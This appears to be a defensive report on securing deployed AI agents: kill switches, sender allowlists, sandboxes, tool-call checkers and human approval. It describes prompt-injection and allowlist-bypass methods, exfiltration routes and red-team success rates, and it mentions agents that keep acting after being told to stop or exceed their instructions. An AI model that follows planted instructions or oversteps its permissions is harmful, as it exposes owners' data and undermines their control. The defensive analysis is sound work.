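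The best argument for keeping some data is that some attacks can't be detected from a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of which may look unremarkable alone, in the hope that one will work. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

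OpenAI accepts the same argument about patterns. One of its examples is an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. But Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said it could find such patterns without keeping customers' data. Its system, Private Safety Processing, leaves the conversations on the customer's infrastructure or encrypts them with keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look across related requests, and according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

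Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

Alerting the customer works well if a criminal has stolen an employee's login, but less well if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's arrangement handles that case somewhat better, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it. But OpenAI then has to judge the customer without reading the conversation, so an honest security firm that triggers an alert may have to hand over the text it wanted to protect. Both designs are clearly better than a choice between storing everything and storing nothing. However, they take technical work to set up and are meant for eligible organisations, which excludes the hobbyist with an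 OpenClaw agent. They also monitor only the use of the model, not the delivery van, so neither would have helped in the case of the sofa.

### Who can switch it off?

Services usually identify a program by its *key*, a secret code that works like a password. Revoking a key cuts the program off from only that service, so different parties can each cut off part of a deployed agent's access.

| Who acts | What they switch off | What may carry on |
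|---|---|---|
| Owner | The gateway | Orders and payments that other systems have already accepted |
| Owner, or the company behind a tool | The agent's key to that tool | The conversation, and every other tool |
| Messaging platform | The agent's account there | The same agent on other channels |
| Provider | The owner's key or account | The gateway, its logins and any scheduled job that doesn't need the model |
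| Customer | Their own chat, by blocking the agent | Everything else |

If the shop notices that its agent is changing delivery addresses for thieves, it should first revoke the agent's key to the delivery system. That stops the harm while still letting customers ask the agent about opening hours. The shop should be able to revoke the key from a device the agent doesn't control, and someone should test this before an emergency.

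A provider can act faster than a shop whose staff are asleep, but its control is less selective. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose access. If a business lost access, its agent could stop working for every customer at once, including one in the middle of reporting a gas leak from a new cooker.

The most developed stopping system that a provider has described publicly is OpenAI's Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026. It covers research inside the company. In *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), Raj explains how it works:

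1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends the ID to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine refuses, and the job gets no more output.

The engines can keep accepting the job's requests for up to 35 seconds after the order, because they store recent permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives, so any delay in noticing the problem adds to the total. The rest of the job's program may keep running, but it can no longer consult the model.

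OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, includes this halt among its safeguards for research models. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT or to a shop's agent. According to Raj, OpenAI has separate tools for taking down the models it serves to the public.

Two features of the design would still suit a much smaller deployment. First, OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because researchers' own programs vary and change too often to be relied on to control it. A shop can likewise put its stop control outside the agent's code. Second, if Control Room itself breaks down, the engines refuse all requests instead of letting every job continue unchecked, as a less careful design would.

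Control Room works because every request passes through engines that OpenAI runs. When someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, they run the engine too. No provider can cut them off by revoking a key, and the publisher can't recall the copies. The machine's owner can shut the model down, but only if they notice the problem and want to stop it.

If the owner doesn't stop an agent, other people have to do it from the outside. An agent needs accounts to reach anyone, so a messaging service can close one, a bank can block a card and a hosting company can shut down a rented server. Each company first has to learn that there is a problem and trace it to the right account, which is harder when no operator has come forward, as with MJ Rathbun.

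## How should an integration decide whose messages reach the model?

A gateway can use ordinary code to drop a stranger's message before the model reads it, whereas revoking a key or closing an account helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

A message should meet the checks in this order:

1. Did the platform really send this message?
2. Which account wrote it?
3. Has the owner approved that account?
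4. In a group, may this member use the agent?
5. Did the member address the agent?
6. Has this sender, or everyone together, sent too much?
7. Which stored conversation should the message join?

The order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, an allowlist can't keep out a forger who can put the owner's ID on a message.

### Did the platform send it?

Many platforms deliver messages by webhook, as a request to a web address that the gateway keeps open. Anyone who discovers the address can also send requests there, with any sender ID they like.

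Platforms can prevent this by signing their requests. The platform and the gateway share a secret key. The platform computes a code from the key and the message using a standard formula, often HMAC-SHA256, and attaches the code to the message. The gateway repeats the calculation and drops the message if the codes differ. A forger without the key can't produce the right code. Someone who intercepts a genuine message could still resend it, so the gateway should also reject old or repeated messages.

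Another solution is for the integration to have no public address. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the Telegram and Discord plugins for Claude Code fetch new messages from the platform, so a forger has nowhere to send a fake one. This suits a program that runs on a user's laptop.

### Which account wrote it?

OpenClaw could tell an owner from an impostor by the account's permanent ID, but on several platforms it also accepted names that the sender could change. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traced this mistake through the software's patches.

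In Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organisations can host themselves, every user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change. If the owner had approved "alice", OpenClaw accepted both the account with that ID and any account with that display name.

Telegram gives every account a permanent number, and users can add an @username, which they can later give up. OpenClaw accepted messages from approved usernames, so whoever claimed an abandoned one would have inherited the previous holder's access to the agent. The developers had an automated test to confirm that a message from an approved username got through, which checked that the feature worked but not that it was safe. When they fixed the flaw, they reversed the test, so that it now passes only if OpenClaw blocks the message.

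OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* now tells owners to list only numbers, and a repair command looks up old usernames and replaces them with numbers. The lookup presumably returns the number of whoever holds the username today, so an owner with an old list should check that each number belongs to the right person.

### Has the owner approved the account?

An allowlist contains the senders whose messages the gateway accepts. The owner can type in the IDs, but few people know their own Telegram number, so both Claude Code and OpenClaw offer pairing. In Claude Code, it works like this:

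1. The new sender messages the bot on Telegram or Discord.
2. The bot replies with a one-time code.
3. The owner approves that code in the Claude Code session on their own computer.
4. The plugin adds the sender's permanent ID to the allowlist.

Anthropic then tells owners to lock the list, after which the plugin silently drops messages from anyone else.

The code lets the owner match a request to a person, but only if that person gives the owner the code. A stranger can create a request by messaging the bot, and then try to get it approved. Anthropic's */discord:access* instructions, which Claude follows when it edits the Discord allowlist, therefore require the code even if only one request is waiting. They also tell Claude to refuse any approval requested through a chat message. These are good rules, but they only work if the model follows them. The allowlist is a file on the same computer,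 so a hijacked agent that could edit files might add a sender anyway.

OpenClaw's pairing codes have eight characters and expire after an hour. By default, only three requests can wait on each channel. This limit keeps strangers from flooding the owner with requests, although three strangers could fill the queue and make a genuine contact wait. If the gateway has no owner on record, the first person approved also gets owner-only commands and the right to approve risky actions. Someone who tests pairing with a friend's phone could therefore give the friend those powers.

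Pairing is one of four policies for direct messages in OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*:

| Policy | What happens to an unknown sender | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing (the default) | They get a code, and the model doesn't see their message | A personal assistant whose owner still expects to add people and can confirm who they are |
| Allowlist | The gateway blocks them without offering a code | An agent with one owner or a small, settled team |
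| Open | The model reads their message | A bot meant for the public, with very few tools |
| Disabled | The gateway ignores all direct messages, even from people it knows | An agent that works only in groups or on a schedule |

An owner who chooses the open policy must also add an asterisk, meaning "everyone", to the allowlist. This makes it hard to open an agent to the public by accident. Claude Code's Discord plugin has no open policy, which makes sense for a tool that can edit its owner's files.

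Claude Code also lets organisations control whether their users can connect channels. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, channels are unavailable until an administrator enables them. For organisations that use API keys from Anthropic's Console, channels are available unless an administrator's central settings block them. In both cases, a user has to turn on a channel for each session. A company that uses both kinds of account should check both settings, since a developer may be able to connect Telegram under one and not the other.

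### May this member use the agent in a group?

Suppose Lena adds her agent to a group chat where she and eleven others are planning a holiday, and she has approved only herself as a sender. If the gateway checks only whether a message came from an approved group, all twelve people can give the agent instructions. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check who sent each message, so that only Lena can instruct the agent.

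OpenClaw checks the group first and then the sender. By default, it blocks groups and members that the owner hasn't listed. A colleague approved to message the agent directly isn't automatically approved to use it in groups.

OpenClaw also accepts that some owners will let every member of a private, trusted group use the agent. This is reasonable for a family that shares a shopping list. But the owner then has to keep track of who is in the group, because anyone who can add members can also give them access to the agent.

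Companies have the same problem in Slack, where Anthropic released an agent called Claude Tag in June 2026. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) explains that in a shared channel the agent uses credentials chosen by an administrator, rather than those of the person asking. By default, anyone in the channel can direct the agent, including newcomers. This is convenient for shared team work, but most Slack workspaces let any member join a public channel, so Anthropic advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private ones. Administrators can also require people to log in with a Claude account before using the agent.

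Checking the sender limits who can start the agent, but it doesn't limit whose words the model reads. OpenClaw's *Groups* treats these as two separate settings. OpenClaw can keep group messages that don't mention the agent, and by default it doesn't filter them by sender when it later supplies them as background. In Lena's group, the possible settings have these effects:

| What the gateway checks | Who can set the agent to work | Whose words the model may read |
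|---|---|---|
| The group | All twelve | All twelve, and anyone they quote or forward |
| The sender, with OpenClaw's default for background text | Lena | All twelve, and anyone they quote or forward |
| The sender, with background text limited to approved people | Lena | Lena, and anyone whose text she pastes into a message |

An allowlist checks only who sent a message, so even the strictest setting can let through text that a stranger wrote. If Lena pastes in a stranger's offer of a cheap villa and asks whether it looks genuine, the gateway correctly identifies her as the sender and lets in any instructions hidden in the offer.

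### Did the member address the agent?

By default, OpenClaw replies in a group only when somebody mentions it, which keeps it from interrupting every conversation and running up a bill. Mentions are poor protection against strangers because anyone can type the agent's name, so OpenClaw checks whether the sender is on the allowlist before it looks for a mention. Replying to one of the agent's messages also counts as a mention, but it doesn't let an unapproved member bypass the allowlist.

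### Has someone sent too much?

An approved sender can still overwhelm an agent, by accident or on purpose. In the two-week study of OpenClaw agents, ten emails with large attachments stopped a mail server. A gateway can limit how many messages each account sends, how large they are and how much work they trigger.

Per-account limits work badly against someone with many accounts. If each account may send 20 messages an hour, a person with 500 accounts can send 10,000. The owner therefore needs an overall limit too, but an attacker can use that up and shut everyone else out. Reserving part of the overall limit for known senders would reduce the damage.

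In July 2026, Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* described spending limits for an organisation and for individual channels, but none for each person within a channel. One person could therefore use up a channel's whole budget. Claude Tag declines work that would exceed a limit, and whoever requested the work can then ask an administrator for more.

### Which conversation should the message join?

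By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages in one session, so an owner can start a conversation on WhatsApp and continue it on Telegram. This works well for one person. But if the owner, Lena, also approves a colleague, the model reads both people's messages as parts of the same conversation. If the colleague asks about Thursday, the model could then mention Lena's job interview.

OpenClaw has a setting that gives each sender a separate session on each channel, and its security audit recommends this setting when it detects several people writing to the agent. But according to OpenClaw, an agent that runs outside a *sandbox*, a closed-off workspace, can by default list, search and read every session on the same gateway. A colleague might therefore still read Lena's conversation by asking the agent to find it. People who don't trust one another need separate gateways, preferably on separate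 machines.

### Who can answer an approval prompt?

Claude Code asks for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or changing a file. If the owner is away from the keyboard, a channel can pass the question on to their phone. The message includes a five-letter ID, and the owner replies "yes" or "no" followed by that ID. Claude Code accepts whichever answer arrives first, from the phone or the keyboard.

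The ID shows which question a reply answers, but not that the reply came from the owner, because any approved sender can reply. Suppose Lena adds her colleague Tom to the allowlist so that he can ask about the progress of some software. If the channel passes on approval prompts, Tom could ask Claude to run a command that copies Lena's files to his own server, and then approve it himself. Tom can approve any action that the prompt was meant to control, just as Lena can, so Anthropic advises owners to approve only people they would trust with that authority.

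Even the real owner may not see the full request on the phone. Claude Code sends a description of the action, which Claude normally writes itself when the action is a command, and at most the first 200 characters of the details. A dangerous instruction could come after that point, so if the preview is cut off, the owner should refuse or go back to the computer.

OpenClaw separates the two powers, which is the better design. People approved after the first owner can chat with the agent but don't become owners. However, OpenClaw by default runs commands on its host machine without asking anyone, so the separation helps only once an owner has turned approvals on. Claude Tag has a similar rule for guests from outside the company. According to Anthropic, nothing happens if a guest clicks "approve".

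### How OpenClaw's checks failed

A security advisory is a published notice of a flaw. By February 2026, OpenClaw had 35 advisories about the part of the software that receives messages, covering 15 platforms. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

- **Allowlist bypasses (13).** OpenClaw compared the allowlist with a name that the sender could change.
- **Webhook failures (10).** OpenClaw accepted requests without properly checking that the platform had sent them. For Twilio, a service for calls and texts, it could skip the check if a request seemed to come from its own machine. But many owners put a *proxy*, a program that relays internet traffic, in front of the gateway, and a proxy can make every outside request look local.
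- **Disclosure or injection flaws (12).** OpenClaw leaked secrets or passed unsafe text to the model. For example, it wrote the secret tokens that control Telegram bots into its debugging logs.

The researchers found the same cause behind all three. Developers had written each platform's adapter separately, with no shared code for checking identities, verifying webhooks or handling secrets. Each adapter's author had to decide which field identified a sender, and many chose a human-readable one. The researchers argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 bypasses.

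That is mostly convincing, but each adapter would still have to give the shared check the right field. A mistake in the shared code would also affect every platform. The developers would need tests that simulate attacks, for instance by renaming an account and trying to get in.

Later discoveries support the diagnosis. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports that after OpenClaw fixed the flaw in its Telegram channel, an automated code search found the same kind of flaw in five more channels. At startup, OpenClaw converted the names on the allowlist to permanent IDs. An attacker who took an approved person's name before a restart could get their own ID onto the list, and a check that compared only IDs would then let them in.

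Two flaws in the plugin for BlueBubbles, a program that connects iMessage to other software, involved the access rules themselves. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) records that an empty allowlist, which should admit nobody, made the pairing and allowlist policies ineffective and let strangers through. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) reports that people approved only for direct messages could also pass the check for groups. That flaw was present in version 2026.2.25, the version in which OpenClaw says it began separating those approvals on Telegram.

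| Flaw | What changed |
|---|---|
| Names accepted in Nextcloud Talk and Telegram | OpenClaw removed name matching and now uses permanent IDs |
| Signature check skipped for Twilio | OpenClaw deleted the exception |
| Empty allowlist in BlueBubbles | Fixed in version 2026.2.22 |
| Direct-message approval accepted in BlueBubbles groups | OpenClaw's current rules require separate approval for groups |
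| Names converted to IDs at startup in Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams | VPNCentral tells owners to install the patched versions and replace names with IDs |

Many of the fixes only removed code, which suggests the safe version would have been no harder to build. Some risk remains because OpenClaw still lets owners use display names in the rules that give particular group members extra tools. Owners should use IDs in those rules too.

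By 15 April 2026, the number of advisories about incoming messages had risen to 119, out of 470 for OpenClaw as a whole. Many more researchers were examining the software by then, so the rise doesn't show that it was getting worse. The figures count flaws, not break-ins, but they suggest that an owner should test an allowlist before relying on it. The simplest test is to message the agent from an account that isn't on the list, then give that account an approved person's name, restart the gateway and try again.

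### Control panels open to the internet

A gateway also has controls for its owner. If those are open to the internet, an attacker can bypass every check on incoming messages without having to send the agent a message.

404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes an attack that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated in January 2026, when OpenClaw was briefly called Moltbot. An attacker could get in through any of the agent's processes that faced the public internet, then reach whatever the owner had connected, including Signal messages. The demonstration did not show how many owners had left this route open.

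O'Reilly said Steinberger responded at once and began releasing fixes, and O'Reilly contributed some himself. But a software update can't fully protect an owner who puts the controls online without a password. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* advises owners to make the gateway reachable only from its own machine or through a private connection that requires a login. It also provides an audit command that checks for exposed controls. Owners should run this command again whenever they change the settings.

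The connection that carries these controls had 121 advisories by mid-April, slightly more than incoming messages had, and Suwansathit and colleagues list seven of the 121 as critical. For an owner, securing this connection is at least as urgent as approving the right senders.

### When anyone may write

A shop can't approve its customers in advance, and a list of banned accounts is weak protection because a banned person can open another account. The shop has to let the model read messages from strangers, so it should ask for proof when a request needs it.

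A question about opening hours needs no proof of identity. A customer who asks where their order is could write from the phone number on the order, or enter a code that the shop sends to that number. A change of address should always require such a code, and the shop must send it to contact details it already has, not to a number supplied in the chat. That would have stopped the thief who found an order confirmation in a recycling bin. The shop's order system, not the model, should check the code.

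A public bot should also have its own gateway and accounts, separate from those of anyone's personal assistant. Each customer needs a separate session, or one customer's address could appear in a reply to another. Limits on what the bot can do matter more than they do for a private agent, since some of the people writing to it will be hostile.

Under OpenClaw's open policy, the asterisk that admits everyone also lets everyone on that channel use the gateway's own typed commands, unless the owner separately lists who may use them. A shop could easily miss this, because customers normally write ordinary sentences and might never try a command.

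Claude Tag offers a useful example for places that are only partly public. By default, it doesn't work in Slack channels that include a guest. In channels shared with another company, Anthropic says it answers only if an administrator has turned it on, and then with limited access. An administrator can also choose a "Channel only" setting, which lets guests talk to Claude but removes the credentials, instructions and memory it would otherwise take from the wider organisation. If a guest joins partway through a conversation, the next message from an employee restarts it with the reduced access. Guests can still use anything attached directly to the channel, so the administrator has to check that too.

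Requiring extra proof also causes trouble for honest people. A customer who has lost the phone on record can't receive the code, and may be contacting the shop for that reason. The shop still needs an employee who can confirm the customer's identity another way.

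## What should the model be allowed to do once a message has reached it?

Sender checks block many hostile messages and better models obey fewer of them, but some will still get through. For example, an approved colleague might forward an email that contains one. An owner should therefore assume that an attack will one day succeed, work out how much harm it could do, and set the agent's permissions accordingly.

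OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls that remaining harm the agent's *blast radius*. An agent that can read thousands of customer files has a much smaller blast radius if it can show them only to the employee who asked.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
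- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data out

A single tool can expose a model to untrusted text, give it access to private data and let it send that data out. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports filed by anyone, open the user's private code and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

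The way out is often the hardest of the three to spot. An agent that can't send email may still leak data through a web address, by opening the page, loading an image from it or giving the user a link to click. Willison found that vendors usually fixed reported attacks by closing the way out. That protects people who use a vendor's product as supplied, but someone who combines tools from several companies can open a new route that none of them checked.

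### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops Willison's idea into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

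Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires a person to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check. The agent can also start a new session with an empty context, which leaves the hostile text behind.

The trifecta is about stolen data, whereas Meta's rule also covers damage. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete the owner's files, but cannot send anything out, lacks one part of the trifecta. It still has all three of Meta's properties, so it needs supervision under Meta's rule. Willison tells users to avoid combining the three parts of the trifecta altogether, while Meta accepts an agent with all three of its properties if it is supervised.

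Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marked combining A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger can make it act, for instance by posting abuse from a company's account. Meta has since relabelled the diagram and describes the rule as a supplement to other precautions. The rule works well for finding dangerous designs, but an agent that satisfies it can still be unsafe.

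### One assistant, limited three ways

Nadia, a freelance photographer, has an AI assistant that reads her email, receives WhatsApp messages from clients and can send messages through both. It has the whole trifecta and all of Meta's properties, so a stranger could send an enquiry with a hidden instruction to forward her latest contracts, and the assistant would be able to follow it.

| What Nadia removes | Protection gained | Usefulness lost | What can still go wrong |
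|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: the assistant reads only messages from people she has approved | Strangers' instructions don't reach the model | It can't handle enquiries from new clients | An approved client may forward hostile text or lose control of an account |
| Private data: she disconnects the mailbox and her files, and the assistant answers from a public price list | There is nothing private to steal | It can't check a booking or find an old email | A hijacked assistant can send insults or scams in her name |
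| Sending: the assistant reports only to Nadia | The data has no route to the attacker | She has to send every reply herself | The assistant may give her a false summary, or delete emails if it has that power |

The mailbox complicates this because it contains both private data and text written by strangers. Even if Nadia restricts WhatsApp to her own number, anyone can still reach the model by email.

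To remove the assistant's ability to send data completely, she also has to stop it from opening web addresses it has written and stop her app from loading images from those addresses. That breaks the trifecta, but to satisfy the Rule of Two, she must also either remove the assistant's ability to delete emails and change her calendar or approve each of those actions.

Restricting sending is probably her best choice, because the assistant can still search and summarise, and she can send a good draft herself in a few seconds. Meta's slightly looser version lets the assistant write freely to trusted recipients, such as her accountant, while a person checks everything else. Letting the assistant reply only to whoever wrote to it would be less safe, because in an attack that person is the attacker.

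### Narrow keys that expire

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task needs. Nadia's assistant could have a key that lets it read mail but not send or delete it. If a hostile email then manipulates the model into trying to delete everything, the mail service rejects the request. Like a robot's force limit, this restriction works even when the model has been manipulated.

OpenAI recommends keys that expire quickly and work for only one task and one service, with the service itself checking what each key permits. Quick expiry helps if someone steals a key, since a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. It helps much less if someone hijacks the agent during a task, because forwarding a contract takes seconds, so narrow permissions help more in that case.

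Some limits are hard to build into a key. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and might try to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked it to sign. OpenAI's answer is to require separate approval for any new commitment.

### Sandboxes, and a test of four agents

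A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that agents need the protections that computers have had for decades. They want the software around a model to stay secure even when someone manipulates the model, just as an operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a scam.

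Researchers tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. In 11, the attacker was someone already allowed to message the agent. The other five used a malicious skill. They monitored each machine at a low level, so they could record what the agent had done as well as what it reported.

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks, out of 16 | Successful attacks on the sandbox, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
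| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 1 |
| IronClaw | Rebuilt with security as a main aim | 7 (4 others didn't apply) | 1 |
| Nanobot | Very small program, with its recommended sandbox on | 7 (1 other didn't apply) | 0 |

The sandboxes blocked most attempts to steal passwords or rewrite the agent's own code, but two attacks worked on every agent. In one, an approved user got the agent to reveal another user's secret. In the other, the agent sent an unsolicited message to a third person. Keeping records and sending messages are part of the agent's job, so an ordinary sandbox allows both. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent leaking a customer database through a web connection that its sandbox permits.

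Pirch and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries, and their main model was Qwen3.5, an open model that rarely refused. When they repeated the OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 worked, although they didn't adapt the attacks to the new model. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 stopped only one of the seven attacks that had worked before. The main table therefore shows what each program permits, but a stronger model can make some of those attacks much harder.

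### Separate agents for public and private work

All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. Nadia can avoid this by running two agents, one public and one private. The public agent answers clients on WhatsApp and has access to her prices and free dates. The private agent reads her mail and has no contact with strangers on WhatsApp.

The two agents still have to exchange some information, or Nadia will need to copy bookings by hand. If the public agent passes on a client's whole message, any hidden instruction goes with it. It is safer to pass on only fixed fields, such as the date, the type of shoot and the number of guests, and have ordinary code reject anything else. A free-text "notes" field would let instructions through again, so Nadia should read those notes herself.

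Her private agent still reads strangers' emails, so it needs its own limit on sending. Meta also describes a single agent that starts a task by researching on the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens private files. Hostile text from the web may still distort its answer, but the agent can no longer send the files to anyone.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

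Some designs use the *dual-LLM pattern*, which separates planning from reading. One model receives only the owner's request and writes the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns a particular piece of information, such as a date.

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to send Thursday's schedule to Maria. The plan is to find the schedule, look up Maria's address in the contacts and send her the schedule. A hostile email could put a wrong time in the schedule, but it couldn't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

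The drawback is that the plan has to anticipate everything. If Maria's automatic reply says she is away and gives a colleague's address, a fixed plan can't adjust. CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind, completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark with many unexpected turns, according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

Their own system, GAAP, lets the model revise its plan and controls where private data can go:

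1. The model writes a plan that refers to private items by name, such as "date of birth", without seeing their values.
2. GAAP runs the plan and attaches a label to each private item. Anything derived from the item carries the same label.
3. Before the plan contacts an outside service, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that item to go to that recipient.
4. If there is no decision on record, GAAP asks the user and can save the answer for next time.

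GAAP also records what each service has received. If an airline has the user's passport number, GAAP treats the airline's later confirmation as if it might contain that number. The model can read a private item only if the user allows it, and the labels then carry over to everything in the next plan.

The researchers tested seven types of attack on 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP blocked every attack. When they used a second model to judge each action instead, five of the seven types succeeded on at least some tasks.

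This protection makes the agent slower and more expensive. Across 157 tasks from two standard benchmarks, the average time per task rose from 28 seconds to 188, and the average cost rose from about 18 cents to 51. GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent on one benchmark and 10% fewer on the other. In a separate run of 100 tasks, it asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task. Nadia could accept a three-minute wait for a reply to an overnight email, but a client in a live WhatsApp chat might give up.

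GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a hijacked agent could still wipe Nadia's calendar or quote a client the wrong price. It doesn't protect anything she types into the request, and it can't help if she approves the wrong recipient. Stanley and colleagues assembled the 20 attack tasks themselves because existing tests didn't fit their design. The test results are strong evidence for the method, but they don't show how well people would use it.

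### A program that checks each tool call

A checker examines every action the model requests before the tool carries it out. AgentTrust, Yang's open-source checker, compares each request with 170 written rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send for review. It also decodes disguised commands, so it can catch a deletion written in numeric codes.

Yang tested it on 300 scenarios, first with the rules alone and then with a language model giving a second opinion on anything the rules hadn't blocked:

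| | Rules alone | Rules and a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| Actions it should have blocked but let through | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Safe actions it didn't simply allow | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| Typical time per action | 1.7 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds |

Adding the model lowered the overall accuracy but made the checker much better at stopping dangerous actions. An owner should look at missed dangerous actions and false alarms separately. For an agent that takes 200 safe actions a day, the rules alone would raise about five false alarms, and the rules and model together about 18. The extra false alarms are acceptable if the agent can move money, but irritating if it only sorts photographs.

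The 95.0% comes from Yang's own scenarios. An early version of the rules scored only 44.3% on them, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to this particular test. Yang also built a second set of 630 scenarios but added rules after seeing what the checker missed there. The scenarios mostly concern commands, files and network requests, so we can infer little from them about an assistant that sends a politely worded email to the wrong person.

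The tests also present each action by itself. AgentTrust has a detector for attacks spread over several steps, but switching it off changed none of the accuracy scores, because no scenario had several steps. Theft from a mailbox usually takes more than one step. Reading an email and sending one are both routine, and the harm comes from doing one after the other.

Anthropic built a checker for Claude Code that relies more on a model's judgement. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can use read-only tools without a check, and can also make edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A classifier checks everything else, including commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read, so neither can mislead it.

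In Anthropic's first published results, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Nadia's assistant could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the Hendersons" as permission to send them a refund.

### Human approval

A model could ask a person before every risky action, but people stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment to find out whether people notice the dangerous ones.

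In one study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work, and one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own work at risk, so Nadia would probably check a message to one of her clients more carefully than they did. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic checker the default. Even so, the gap is very large, and a designer shouldn't rely on a person to catch a rare bad request among dozens of good ones.

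Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the plans may be poor, but people also seem to read more carefully when a question covers a whole piece of work. Nadia's assistant should therefore search her mail without asking and stop for her approval only when a message is ready to send.

The approval screen should then show her the full text, the attachments and the real address. Ordinary code can highlight an address she has never written to. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly relies on the automatic checker for all his own coding but reads Claude's reviews of other people's code before they go out.

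### Better models or firmer limits?

Some developers expect training to make models so resistant to manipulation that many of these restrictions become unnecessary. Anthropic's August results are the best evidence for that view. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the attempts worked against three recent Claude models with the automatic checker on. Even with no checker and no approval prompts, the average success rate was 0.09%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

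The choice of model made a large difference. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, so it doesn't measure their complete products.

Critics of this approach want limits that hold even if the model obeys the attacker. Willison points out that a filter that stops 95% of attacks would be a failure in web security. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted. In a commentary on Meta's rule, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger complains that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still present prompt injection as fixable.

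Zero successes is also less conclusive than it looks. Repeating a scenario ten times reveals less than trying ten different ones. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4% of such attacks could still work. The attackers had also refined their methods against an older Claude model, and someone who practised on the current one might do better.

The two sides disagree most about how an attacker behaves. A model that resists 99.9% of attempts is excellent protection against a careless spammer, but an access key without permission to send mail is far safer against someone who can keep trying messages until one works. For private mail, payments and permanent deletion, the critics have the better argument.

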